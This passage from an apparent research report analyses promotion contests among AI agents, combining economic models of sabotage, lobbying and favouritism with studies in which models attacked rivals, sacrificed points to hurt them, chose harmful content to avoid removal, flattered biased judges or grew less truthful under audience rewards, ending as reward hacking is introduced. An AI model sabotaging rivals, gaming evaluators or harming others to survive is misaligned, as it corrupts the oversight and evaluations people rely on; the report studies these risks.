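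All three systems reward the supervisor for what its team produces, whereas a promotion tournament based on coding rewards an agent for its own earlier work. The small Conductor was a better supervisor than GPT-5, though it would have had little chance of beating GPT-5 in such a tournament.

### Teams that do not use their experts

A team may not use its best agent's knowledge even when it knows which agent is best at the task. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of four agents with no supervisor. The agents discussed a problem for four rounds, and a majority vote decided the team's answer. In one task, taken from research on human teams, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent had NASA's reasoning about every item, and in some runs the others knew that this agent was the expert.

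The teams' rankings had 82% more error than the expert's own ranking when the agents knew who the expert was, and 79% more when they did not. In a similar exercise about a fire at sea, the figures were 59% and 56%. According to earlier research that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams perform as well as the expert once they know who the expert is.

The agents' conversations suggest why the AI teams fell short. An expert would explain why a heating unit was of little use on the sunlit side of the moon, and another agent would propose moving it halfway up the list as a compromise. Teams did worse when they compromised more and when the expert gave way to the others, and better when the others deferred to the expert. Larger teams also fell further short of their expert.

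These tasks used two small, older models. Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models on five benchmarks and report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a perfect team, which would give the right answer whenever at least one member had it. When the agents knew who had the most expertise on each question, the team beat its best single member on four of the five benchmarks, for example by 36% to 29% on the very difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Without that information, the team was slightly worse than its best member on four benchmarks and about 10 points worse on the mathematics benchmark.

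The best argument for promoting the strongest worker is that giving it the final decision could help a team whose main problem is watering down its expert's answer. This may be why promoting the strong web agent on GAIA helped in AGORA, although promoting a reader on LoCoBench preceded a collapse. Pappu and colleagues did not test a team with the expert in charge. The experts in their study sometimes gave in to weaker colleagues, and an expert with the final say might do the same.

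### What the power to reject work adds

Even a well-chosen supervisor needs powers that improve the work. In their experiment on laptop reports, Agachan and colleagues compared a Manager that could send work back with one that could only comment. Each team also had a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer and a Critic. For each of the 43 laptops, they assigned models to these roles at random and used the same assignment in both teams.

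The judges rated the comment-only teams' reports higher for utility, by 0.42 standard deviations of the difference between paired reports (*p* = 0.009), and for clarity, by 0.34 (*p* = 0.030). Strategic depth (how well a report connected a laptop's flaws to the business) and analysis of what caused the flaws contributed about equally to the gap in utility, but only the difference in strategic depth was statistically reliable. The gap in clarity came mostly from conciseness.

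| Average per report | Manager can only comment | Manager can reject work |
|---|---|---|
| Utility (out of 5) | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Strategic depth (out of 5) | 4.70 | 4.56 |
| Conciseness (out of 5) | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The results suggest that revision caused the loss of quality. In 11 of the 43 runs, the Manager never sent anything back, and those reports scored slightly higher than their comment-only counterparts, though the difference could easily be chance. In the other 32 runs, clarity tended to be lower when the Manager demanded more revisions. Across all the runs, it was about 0.14 points lower for each revision demanded. This could partly be because the Manager demands more revisions when drafts are weak, and the figure halves without three runs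 in which the Manager asked for more revisions than the limit allowed.

The Writer's first draft resembled the comment-only team's report, but the second contained almost two more hedging words per 1,000. In revising, the Writer typically kept 88% of the earlier text and added qualifications rather than rethinking the analysis.

It is less certain that readers would mind. The five judges often disagreed about how good a report was, although all five favoured the comment-only teams on utility. The result for clarity depends more on which judges and statistical test are used. Two people compared the reports for 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written which. One preferred the comment-only report in 14 of 20 cases, and the other in 7 of 19. Extra caution might even be an improvement if the first draft was too confident, and Agachan and colleagues did not check whether the analytical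 claims were true.

The two Managers also differed in more than the power to reject work. The one with that power read everything the team had written so far, while the other read only the latest piece. The models were given their roles at random, so the experiment also does not show what happens when the Manager is an agent chosen for its judgement, which might send back fewer good drafts.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when the Manager can verify the work and harms it when the Manager can only give an opinion. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first. The researchers could check only the laptops' technical specifications against known answers, and 85 of the 86 reports stated every specification correctly. The Manager had almost nothing to fix there, so the experiment could not show whether verification makes authority useful.

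Agachan and colleagues base that half of the conclusion on other researchers' results, in which hierarchies did better on questions with short, checkable answers. Those comparisons were between whole systems, so something other than authority may explain the difference. Agachan and colleagues propose a direct test in which some teams revise their work when it fails a check and others revise when the Manager judges it necessary.

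The conclusion is plausible for the five coding agents. A failed test identifies a fault that the worker can repair, whereas a request for a better report may only produce a more cautious one. But a script can also reject failing code, as in Claude Code agent teams. If rejection is useful because the work can be verified, the developer could get most of the benefit without giving any agent the power to reject work, and it would matter less which agent won the tournament.

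## Sabotage of rival agents

A coding contest can put a poor supervisor in charge because coding and supervising take different skills. If agents can sabotage each other, the winner may not even be the best coder. For example, if agent A has solved 15 tasks and agent B has solved 14, B can win by solving two more or by making two of A's solutions fail. Economists have modelled sabotage in promotion contests since the 1980s and have measured it in people. The evidence on AI agents is thinner and mostly concerns hostile language or a willingness to do harm, not damage to a rival's work.

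### Adding sabotage to the model

Sabotage adds one term to the basic tournament model:

A's output = A's effort + A's luck − B's sabotage

Effort *e* reduces an agent's payoff by *c*·*e*²/2, as before, and sabotage *s* reduces the saboteur's payoff by *k*·*s*²/2. *k* is high if sabotage is difficult, risky or unpleasant.

The winner depends only on the difference between the two outputs, and a unit of sabotage changes that difference by as much as a unit of effort. Each therefore raises the expected prize at the same rate, *W*·*g*(0), where *W* is the gap between the prizes and *g*(0) measures how often luck produces a near tie. A contestant adds sabotage until its marginal cost, *k*·*s*, reaches that rate:

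*s* = *W*·*g*(0)/*k*

A larger prize therefore increases both effort and sabotage. The table uses the numbers from the earlier example, with *c* = 1, *W* = 2 and *g*(0) = 0.28.

| Cost of sabotage | Effort | Sabotage | Net output per contestant | Cost to each contestant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage impossible | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| *k* = 4 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| *k* = 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
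| *k* = 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.32 |

When *k* = 1, each contestant destroys as much as the other produces. Each still wins half the time, so both would be better off if neither could sabotage.

More precise measurement makes both effort and sabotage more attractive. Averaging over four tasks doubles *g*(0), so it also doubles the sabotage in the formula if the damage affects all four tasks. A developer who lengthens a contest to reduce luck may therefore get more sabotage as well as a more reliable ranking.

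### Why a smaller prize can be better

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that when pay depends on relative performance, some compression of wages is efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour. In the model, if a unit of output is worth 1 to the employer, who has to compensate workers for their costs, the best prize gap is about 3.54 without sabotage and about 2.13 when sabotage is possible and *k* = 4. In the second case, moving to the smaller gap lowers output but lowers the workers' costs by more, so the net gain per worker rises from 0.125 to 0.225.

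A smaller prize can raise total output. Suppose *k* = 1 but any amount of sabotage carries an extra penalty of 0.1, for example because the saboteur might get caught. With a prize gap of 2, sabotage is still worthwhile despite the penalty, and net output is zero. With a gap of 1.5, it isn't, so the contestants don't sabotage each other and produce 0.42 each.

When the prize is authority, a designer can make it smaller by withholding some of the supervisor's powers, especially the power to remove agents. If the winner can remove agents, the losers risk removal as well as missing a promotion, which widens the gap between winning and losing for any agent that responds to such a threat.

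An AI agent that ignores the offer of promotion has no reason to sabotage rivals for it. Training that rewarded winning could still produce sabotage, because a win would earn the same reward whether it came from better code or from a rival's code breaking. Training against harmful behaviour would make sabotage less likely, much like a higher *k*.

### The best contestant as the main target

With three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose a victim. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, found that more capable members of an organisation attract more attacks, so the most capable may not have the best chance of promotion.

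If everyone expects the same contestant to finish first, the others can gain only by sabotaging that favourite, because lowering anyone else's output leaves the favourite ahead. In the five-agent coding contest, suppose B, C, D and E each make A, the best coder, fail one task. A falls from 15 to 11 and B wins with 14, even though no agent did much damage alone.

*Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), reports evidence for this pattern in people. In judo world championships, athletes committed more fouls against higher-ranked opponents. In three-person laboratory contests, whoever led before the final round suffered the most sabotage. Weaker contestants may also have less to gain from honest work, so sabotage can be relatively attractive to them even against a single rival.

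In some models with several rounds, contestants sabotage weak rivals early to eliminate them, rather than targeting the strongest. In a knockout contest, the strongest contestant may help the weaker contestant in the other semi-final to get an easier opponent in the final.

The threat of sabotage can also change behaviour before anyone attacks. A contestant that expects the leader to become a target has a reason to hold back in early rounds, and Chowdhury and Gürtler describe experiments in which people did so. Keeping interim results secret restored some of their effort. In AGORA, by contrast, competing agents see how their scores compare. If agents responded as people do, an able agent might deliberately score below its ability until the last contest before a promotion.

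Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, analyse how the number of prizes affects who wins. In their model, sabotage of strong contestants in a single-prize contest often leaves contestants of different ability with equal chances of promotion. With several prizes, sabotage shifts towards the weak, which makes the best contestants easier to identify. A developer with only one supervisory post to fill could still use the first contest to choose several finalists.

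### More contestants, less sabotage?

Effort improves a contestant's position against every rival, while sabotage usually affects only one. With two equal contestants, lowering the rival's output by 1 is as useful as raising one's own by 1. With five, it is only a quarter as useful, because it helps against only one of the four rivals. The other three also benefit from the damage without having to do any sabotage themselves.

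Suppose *k* = 4 and the difficulty of sabotage depends only on its total amount, not on how a contestant divides it among rivals. Sabotage is then a quarter of effort with two contestants and a sixteenth with five. Adding contestants would lower this ratio less if each new rival were easy to attack.

The argument also fails when one act damages every rival. An agent that corrupts a file the other four depend on gains as much from each unit of damage as from a unit of its own effort. In line with this, Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the number of contestants made no difference in an experiment where sabotage reduced every opponent's output.

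Comparing contestants with an outsider also weakens the incentive to sabotage, because a saboteur can't reach the outsider. For example, a developer could consider promoting an agent that had worked on the same tasks in a separate environment. Sabotaging a teammate would not help the saboteur beat that agent.

### Experiments with chosen levels of sabotage

Sabotage is hard to study in real firms because people hide it. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) therefore studies it in a laboratory, where participants could choose it openly. The 336 students played in groups of one employer and three workers, and kept the same roles for 30 rounds.

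In each round, the employer chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes. Each worker then chose an effort level from 0 to 100 and a sabotage level from 0 to 50, both of which cost the worker money. Sabotage reduced the output of both other workers. A random number between −60 and 60 represented luck, and the worker with the highest output won.

For self-interested workers who are indifferent to risk, the theory predicts effort equal to 7/24 of the prize gap and sabotage equal to 1/12 of it. With a gap of 120, each worker would choose 35 units of effort and 10 of sabotage. Since each worker has two rivals, sabotage would destroy 20 of the 35 units and leave a net output of 15.

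As the theory predicts, participants chose more effort and more sabotage when the gap was larger. Raising total pay while keeping the gap the same increased effort but did not change sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch interpret the extra effort as workers returning the employer's generosity. Less sabotage would also have helped the employer, but a worker who cut back would have been less likely to win.

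The basic version of the experiment used neutral language, with workers choosing "number A" and "number B". Sabotage fell significantly when the instructions described a workplace, with words such as "employer" and "employee", and called the destructive activity "sabotage". Since the instructions changed in both ways at once, the word "sabotage" may not explain the whole effect. Letting everyone in a group exchange messages also reduced sabotage, because groups agreed on equal pay and higher output. According to the published version of *Sabotage in Tournaments*, employers chose contests more often when sabotage was impossible.

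### When rivals judge the work

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, studied sabotage that leaves the work itself intact. They asked 160 students, in groups of eight, to prepare letters and handwritten envelopes for 30 minutes. The students then counted one another's envelopes and rated the quality of a sample. An experimenter did the same, and a US Postal Service letter carrier later assessed the work independently.

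In one version, students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. A second version added a $25 bonus for the most productive student. In both, only the experimenter's assessment affected pay. A third version kept the bonus but based pay and ranking on the average assessment by the experimenter and the other students, so a student could improve their chance of winning by underrating rivals.

When only the experimenter's assessment counted, the bonus raised output by about 1.1 envelopes per student, though this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). When the students' assessments counted too, output was about 2.5 envelopes lower than in the contest without them, and lower than with no bonus at all. The opportunity for sabotage therefore more than cancelled the contest's effect on effort.

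Students in the third version credited their rivals with about two fewer quality-adjusted envelopes than the letter carrier did. They also seem to have worked less because they expected to be underrated themselves. Only 60% of them thought their rivals would report their output correctly, compared with 88% of participants overall. Students in a contest underrated one another by almost one envelope even when their ratings had no effect on pay, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (*p* = 0.09). Students who weren't in a contest tended to rate one another generously.

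Many agent systems already use agents to judge other agents' work. A promotion contest that relied on those reviews would let contestants influence the ratings that decide their own promotion, as in the third version. Expecting unfair reviews might not discourage an AI agent as it did the students, but biased ratings could still get the wrong agent promoted.

### Evidence from sport and firms

Sport provides most of the evidence on sabotage outside laboratories, because referees record fouls. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe how teams in Spanish football leagues fielded more attackers but also more defenders, and committed more fouls, after a win became worth three points instead of two. In judo, a 2009 rule change let athletes commit one offence without a penalty, and total offences rose. Both results fit the model, in which sabotage increases with a larger prize or a lighter penalty. However,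 fouls and defensive tactics are imperfect measures of sabotage, since a defender can play well without harming anyone unfairly.

Handicaps make a contest closer, which makes effort more useful but also sabotage, a drawback that the basic model leaves out. In British horse racing, stronger horses carry extra weight in some races, and jockeys interfere with one another more often in those races.

Rankings may be enough to prompt sabotage, even without a formal prize. In an experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss, participants received fixed pay but learned how they ranked. Some paid to damage others' results, and effort was lower than when participants saw the rankings but could not interfere. If agents respond to rank as people do, a developer who publishes a leaderboard only for information could therefore create a contest.

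Sabotage can also mean withholding help. In a survey of Australian employees, people helped their colleagues less when pay depended more on relative performance. Microsoft once ranked employees against each other, and an engineer there reported that people would "openly sabotage other people's efforts". Some withheld information so that colleagues could not get ahead. AGORA's competition rules direct agents to share as little as possible, so less sharing under those rules is not evidence that the agents chose to hurt their rivals.

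### Hostility in the Hunger Game Debate

The agents in the Hunger Game Debate experiment, where losing meant removal from the platform, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Ma and colleagues used a language model to rate each proposal for flattery, alarmist language, exaggerated claims and aggressiveness, then averaged the ratings to measure "over-competition".

The competitive prompt raised this average from 0.07 to 0.19 on web searches, from 0.25 to 1.15 on research questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays. Aggressiveness is the closest of the four ratings to sabotage because it covers attempts to weaken an opponent's standing. It rose particularly sharply on research questions.

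| Task | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Research questions | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.62 |

The fair judge scored the proposals for qualities such as feasibility and gave advice after each round. This feedback also raised factual accuracy from 0.10 to 0.21 on research questions and from 0.26 to 0.36 on essays, although accuracy on web searches halved. On essays, the share of cases in which an agent's proposals drifted off topic had risen from 14.7% to 80.7% under competition, but the fair judge reduced it to 9.1%.

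A biased judge that always praised one agent did not solve the problem. Aggressive and alarmist language became less common, but flattery increased. Flattery is a problem in any contest where contestants can influence the evaluator.

Ma and colleagues also let the agents judge one another. After each round, every agent named the worst proposal, and the majority vote decided which agent left. This made the proposals less combative, but the explanations for the votes became more combative as the debate went on. A language model rated the explanations for scapegoating, meaning deliberately criticising an opponent to protect oneself. The rating rose between the first and third rounds from 0.08 to 0.42 on essays and from 0.04 to 0.48 on research questions.

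The votes still largely followed quality, roughly matching the models' positions in a public ranking. o3 won more than half the debates, and Claude Opus 4 usually left first. If the agents had mainly attacked their strongest rival, as in Chen's model, o3 should have left early. But the agents were voting for the worst proposal, and an agent that only wants to avoid last place has less reason to attack the leader. A vote for the best proposal would better test whether agents underrate a strong rival.

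Agents in the group of ten were somewhat less aggressive than those in the group of four, with average ratings of 0.90 instead of 1.59 on research questions and 0.96 instead of 1.17 on essays. The sabotage model predicts this, but the larger group included six additional models, which may have been less combative. Ma and colleagues conclude that group size made no significant difference.

The debate shows that a competitive prompt can lead an agent to criticise its rivals. But no agent could alter another's proposal, and harsh criticism may be correct. To tell sabotage from honest criticism, researchers would need an independent measure of the criticised work, such as the letter carrier's assessment of the envelopes.

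### Giving up points to hurt a rival

A point-allocation game offers a more direct test of willingness to harm. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave eight models a choice between four options, each of which awarded points to the model and to a rival. In one version, the options were:

| Option | Points for the model | Points for the rival | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
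| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

A model maximizing only its own points should choose A. Choosing D instead gives it six fewer points and the rival 13 fewer. Each model chose once without information about the competition, again after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and a third time after seeing the rival's supposed choice.

The models behaved very differently. Llama 4 Maverick shifted towards options that heavily penalized the rival, even when they also hurt its own score. Mistral Small 3.2 consistently chose a cooperative option and cited fairness as its reason. A Qwen3 model cooperated at first, but after the rival made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the rival's score. People in sabotage experiments also retaliate. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that the threat of retaliation can deter sabotage, but that actual retaliation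 can start a destructive cycle.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 chose option B every time, usually with an ethical justification. In the table above, B gives up one point to turn a deficit of two into a lead of three, so this choice alone cannot show whether the models were exercising restraint or trying to win.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also adapted psychologists' envy questionnaires, including situations in which a peer gets a promotion for the same work. Some answers were openly hostile. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, called another model's superiority "infuriating" and proposed looking for weaknesses to exploit. Such answers are weak evidence about behaviour at work, since a model can use envious language without acting on it. The game is better evidence because it involved a choice, but the points were worth nothing and the rival's moves were only assumed.

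### Harmful choices under threat of removal

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents would harm third parties to survive. Each agent chose an internet meme about a news event and posted it in an online community of its choice. Popular posts earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, such as those that dehumanised a group or advocated violence. A simulated moderator removed 30% of the harmful memes, and the designers set the rewards so that these memes earned less on average than the best alternative.

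Ten models first played alone, and all ten chose harmful memes more often when the prompt said they needed to reach a target to stay in the simulation. The average increase was 14.8 percentage points. In a separate test of three models, a higher target alone raised the rate of harmful choices by 9.3 points, and a higher target with a threat of removal raised it by 29.3. Adding a history of losses to the prompt reduced the effect to 14.4 points, so its size depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

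The ten agents then played in a tournament in which each saw the others' karma. The top three finishers chose harmful memes in 22–23% of rounds, while the bottom two did so in 88% and 92%. But an agent that chose harmful memes in half of its rounds finished fourth, ahead of two that did so in 29%. The winner earned 74,309 karma and the last agent 32,465. According to Sakib and colleagues, nine of the ten agents would have earned more by replacing their harmful choices with good ones.

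This result depends on the rewards the designers chose. It shows that agents may do harm even when they don't benefit from it, but it doesn't show that honest agents tend to win contests. In a promotion tournament, successful sabotage improves the saboteur's rank by definition, so only detection or some other drawback can outweigh that gain.

Agents chose harmful memes in 63.3% of rounds after a removal and 34.5% of rounds after no removal. Sakib and colleagues take this to mean that the penalty did not deter them. But agents that often post harmful memes also have more posts removed, so they account for more of the rounds after a removal. The same gap could appear even if removals made every agent slightly more careful.

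Both *MemeEconomy* and the Hunger Game Debate threatened agents with removal, which may affect a model differently from the offer of a promotion. The harm in *MemeEconomy* also fell on the public rather than competitors. None of these experiments gave agents both a chance to damage a rival's work and a supervisory post to compete for. AGORA had such a post but did not measure sabotage.

Carpenter and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt to AI agents. Coding agents could review one another's solutions, with hidden tests replacing the letter carrier as the independent judge of quality. In one condition the reviews would decide which agent became supervisor, and in the other they would have no effect. Any additional underrating of good solutions in the first condition would measure how much agents sabotage rivals to gain authority.

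### What a team of agents shares

An agent can sabotage a rival only through something that connects them. In most teams, the main connections are reviews, files, messages and task assignments. An honest mistake in any of these can look like sabotage.

| Shared resource | Possible sabotage | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Rejecting good work or giving it a low score | The reviewer is strict or misunderstands the work |
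| Files | Overwriting a rival's code or breaking a test it depends on | Two agents edit the same file without coordinating |
| Messages | Giving false information or withholding a discovery | The sender is wrong or doesn't realise that the discovery matters |
| Task assignment | Taking the easy tasks or giving a rival unsuitable ones | The choice seems to fit each agent's skills |

A team's design determines how easy each kind of sabotage is. In Claude Code agent teams, teammates claim tasks from a shared list, so a fast agent could take the easiest work. Agents that OpenAI's Agents API runs in one session share files, whereas Groth's coding agents work on separate copies of the code, which makes it harder for one to damage another's work before someone combines the copies.

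An investigator can use logs to find out which agent changed a file or rejected a solution, but not always why. Sabotage by withholding information is especially hard to detect because there is no harmful action to find. The investigator would have to show that the agent had the information, that a teammate needed it, and that the agent had reason to know the teammate needed it.

The scoring rule matters as much as access. AGORA scores agents by the results of the team sessions they join, so an agent that ruins a teammate's work usually lowers its own score too. It gains an advantage only if the damage affects sessions it does not join. Individual scores on separate tasks measure each agent's ability better, but they also let an agent gain from a rival's failure without lowering its own score.

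## Lobbying for the post and holding on to it

An agent can also win a promotion by swaying the evaluator, without doing better work or damaging a rival's. Economists call such efforts influence activities. In a firm, they include flattering the boss, collecting credentials and slanting reports. A coding agent might write a confident summary of mediocre code, or find out what the tests check and satisfy only that. A supervisor can use the same methods to keep its post.

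### Dividing effort between work and lobbying

Suppose each contestant has a fixed budget of effort, *T*, to divide between work, *w*, and lobbying, *l*. The evaluator can't fully tell them apart, so the score is

score = *w* + *b*·*l*

where *b* is the number of points that a unit of lobbying adds. Since *w* = *T* − *l*, the score equals *T* + (*b* − 1)·*l*. If *b* is below 1, lobbying lowers the score and contestants only work. If *b* is above 1, they only lobby. With a budget of 10, an agent that only works scores 10, while one that only lobbies scores 9 if *b* is 0.9 and 11 if *b* is 1.1. A slightly more impressionable evaluator can therefore reduce the contestants' output from 10 each to nothing.

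The change is more gradual if each extra unit of work adds less than the one before. Suppose work adds 4√*w* points instead of *w*. A contestant with a budget of 10 still spends it all on work when *b* is 0.5, but starts lobbying once *b* exceeds about 0.63. It spends 6 units on lobbying when *b* is 1 and 9 when *b* is 2. Coding may be like this, because once an agent's code passes most of the tests, more checking adds little, but a better summary could still impress a judge.

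### Why honest evaluators still bear the cost

Milgrom and Roberts (1990) distinguish lobbying from corruption. A corrupt manager sells favours, and a firm can avoid that by appointing someone honest. But lobbying creates influence costs even if the decision maker is honest and intelligent. Staff spend time on persuasion, slanted information leads to worse decisions, and rules that prevent lobbying also cause some bad decisions. The person who wins the post gains, while the firm bears most of these costs.

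Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, explains why employees care enough to lobby. Contracts usually don't compensate them for decisions made after they join, and changing jobs is costly. A manager's choice can therefore leave an employee much better or worse off.

The people with a stake in a decision often have the information it requires, so the decision maker can't stop listening to them. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the military for information about military spending and can't separate concern for national security from career ambitions and rivalry between the services in what it hears. A developer who learns about a team of agents mainly from the supervisor's reports has a similar problem.

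Correcting scores for lobbying doesn't stop the lobbying. Suppose an evaluator knows that every contestant's lobbying adds 3 points, and subtracts 3 from each score. Agent A's work is worth 14, so A scores 17 and the evaluator correctly arrives at 14. If A stopped lobbying, the evaluator would still subtract 3 and arrive at 11. Every contestant therefore has to lobby to get a fair assessment, although nobody gains an advantage.

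Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, models this situation with two managers who disagree about what to do. A manager who doesn't control a decision can distort the information on which the other bases it. In equilibrium,

lobbying = *N* × *a* × *D* × *φ*

where *N* is the number of decisions the lobbyist doesn't control, *a* is how much the lobbyist cares about them, *D* is how far apart the two managers' preferred decisions are, and *φ* is the weight the decision maker gives to the information.

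More reliable information has a higher *φ*, so it attracts more lobbying. In the earlier example of five coding agents, the corresponding weight rose from 0.17 with 20 tasks to 0.68 with 200. A persuasive style that added one point to an agent's average score would therefore raise the evaluator's estimate four times as much in the longer contest.

In Powell's model, the decision maker corrects perfectly for lobbying, so the only harm is the wasted effort. Milgrom and Roberts expect lobbying to also lead to worse decisions when the information is too complex to correct.

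### Taking the choice away

An evaluator might promise to ignore lobbying, but Milgrom and Roberts argue that such promises are hard to keep. For example, a manager might promise to promote the most productive worker so that everyone works hard. But once the work is done, the manager would rather promote whoever seems best qualified for the new job. Workers who expect this will improve their credentials instead of working as hard at their current jobs.

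A firm can discourage lobbying by limiting the manager's discretion. Milgrom recommends this especially for decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. Choosing a supervisor from five equally good coding agents would be such a decision if the agents wanted the post.

In an essay from the same year, Milgrom and Roberts describe three remedies. A firm can limit access to decision makers, change its criteria to favour people who do productive work well, or pay people to direct their effort where the firm wants it. Milgrom and Roberts show that an efficient firm uses payment only as a last resort.

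The second remedy is an argument for promotion tournaments. If the post goes to the agent that solves the most tasks, an agent that wants it has to solve tasks, provided it can't fake the results. The drawback is that the firm sometimes promotes a good worker who manages badly.

Other rules have similar drawbacks. Promotion by seniority gives employees little reason to flatter the boss, but it can put a less able person in charge. Managers who refuse to hear from employees avoid lobbying but also miss useful suggestions. Milgrom and Roberts observe that Japanese firms combined promotion based largely on seniority with small pay differences among people of similar age, so employees could take part in decisions with little to gain from distorting them.

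Dividing control can also lower the cost of lobbying. In Powell's model, suppose both managers care equally about two decisions. If one manager controls both, the other lobbies twice as hard as either would if each controlled one. The cost rises with the square of each manager's effort, so dividing control halves the total. But the two decisions may then fit together less well.

A developer can keep a promise about promotion more easily than a manager can, by having a script choose the winner. In AGORA, agents could not win the post by arguing for it, but nobody could overrule the script when it promoted a LoCoBench reader because of one missed task.

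### Favouritism

An evaluator can be biased without any lobbying. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, model a supervisor who likes some subordinates more than others and reports on their performance. The firm has some information of its own and penalises reports that differ from it. The supervisor's bias is then

bias = *η* × *τ* / *λ*

where *η* is how much the supervisor likes the worker, *τ* is how strongly the report affects the worker's pay, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. If *η* is negative, the supervisor understates the worker's performance. Doubling the weight of the report doubles the bias, so assessments become less honest when more depends on them. Prendergast and Topel cite evidence that supervisors in the US Navy adjusted their ratings to get the outcomes they wanted.

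Supervisors in this model also rate everyone too close to the average, because they try to guess what the firm already believes. This doesn't change the ranking by itself, but it means that less favouritism is needed to change it. If one worker is 2 points better than another and the supervisor halves the gap, a bias of 1.2 points towards the weaker worker would reverse the order.

The firm's best response is often to give more weight to measures that nobody can corrupt, such as seniority, even if they contain less information. The firm can also use the supervisor's reports to assign people to jobs but not to set their pay. Because the job is the reward in a promotion tournament, the tournament can't separate the two.

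Heavier penalties have a drawback too. In an earlier version of the paper, Prendergast and Topel (1993) warned that monitoring supervisors directly can create "yes men". Similarly, a developer who rated an AI judge by how often it agreed with another model might get a judge that predicts the other model's opinion instead of assessing the work.

Prendergast and Topel conclude that favouritism can benefit a firm. Supervisors value power over their subordinates' pay, so the firm can offer it in place of some of their salary. In the simplest version of the model, the benefit of this power to supervisors outweighs the harm to workers from the added risk. Developers have no reason to expect this benefit from AI judges, since they don't have to pay them.

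### Playing to an audience

An AI agent comes closest to lobbying when it produces what the evaluator rewards instead of what the task requires. It can do this without intending to persuade anyone, because training can make winning behaviour more common whether or not it is honest.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

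El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals on new items. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table shows the results of the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference to the audience's choices.

| Task | Model | Trained model's win rate (%) | False content before (%) | False content after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
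| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

False content increased in five of the six cases, despite instructions to be truthful. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in social media posts. People's preferences were similar to the simulated audience's. They preferred Llama's product descriptions from after training to those from before it in 520 of 925 comparisons.

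Most of the trained models' messages still contained no false claims, and such claims do not seem to explain all of the gains. Qwen misrepresented products about 40% more often after training but won hardly any more sales. Llama's social media posts became more popular as they became more accurate. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for pleasing an audience can make it less honest, but not that the dishonesty pleased the audience.

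This training resembles a tournament in which a model's own attempts compete for reinforcement. No agent gained authority, and both models are small by current standards. But a developer who trained coding agents on a judge's preferences would create a similar incentive.

### Judges with tastes of their own

Language models that act as judges can favour longer answers, the answer they read first, or writing that resembles their own. These tendencies differ between models. If an agent can discover them, it can gain points by catering to them without improving its work, so they correspond to *b* in the simple score.

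A judge's preference for writing like its own is close to favouritism. If the judge and agent A run on the same model, A may have an advantage that can't be seen in its instructions or logs. Unlike a human supervisor, the judge has no obvious reason to become more biased when a post is at stake, but researchers could test whether it does by telling it what its scores will decide.

A panel of judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since several models can share a preference that people lack. In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, all five model judges rated the comment-only teams' reports as more useful, but only one of the two human readers preferred them.

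Developers can check an AI judge in ways that would be impractical with a manager. They can ask it to compare the same two answers in both orders, or add padding to an answer and see whether its score rises. They can also remove the agents' names and rewrite all the answers in one style. If the winner changes, the judge was responding to something other than the work.

Contestants can exploit a judge's bias if they can predict it. In the Hunger Game Debate, for example, agents used more flattery when the judge always praised one of them.

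### Cheating on the measure

Replacing the judge with a script removes flattery, but agents still have an incentive to reward hack, meaning to satisfy the measure without doing the task. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test covers ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

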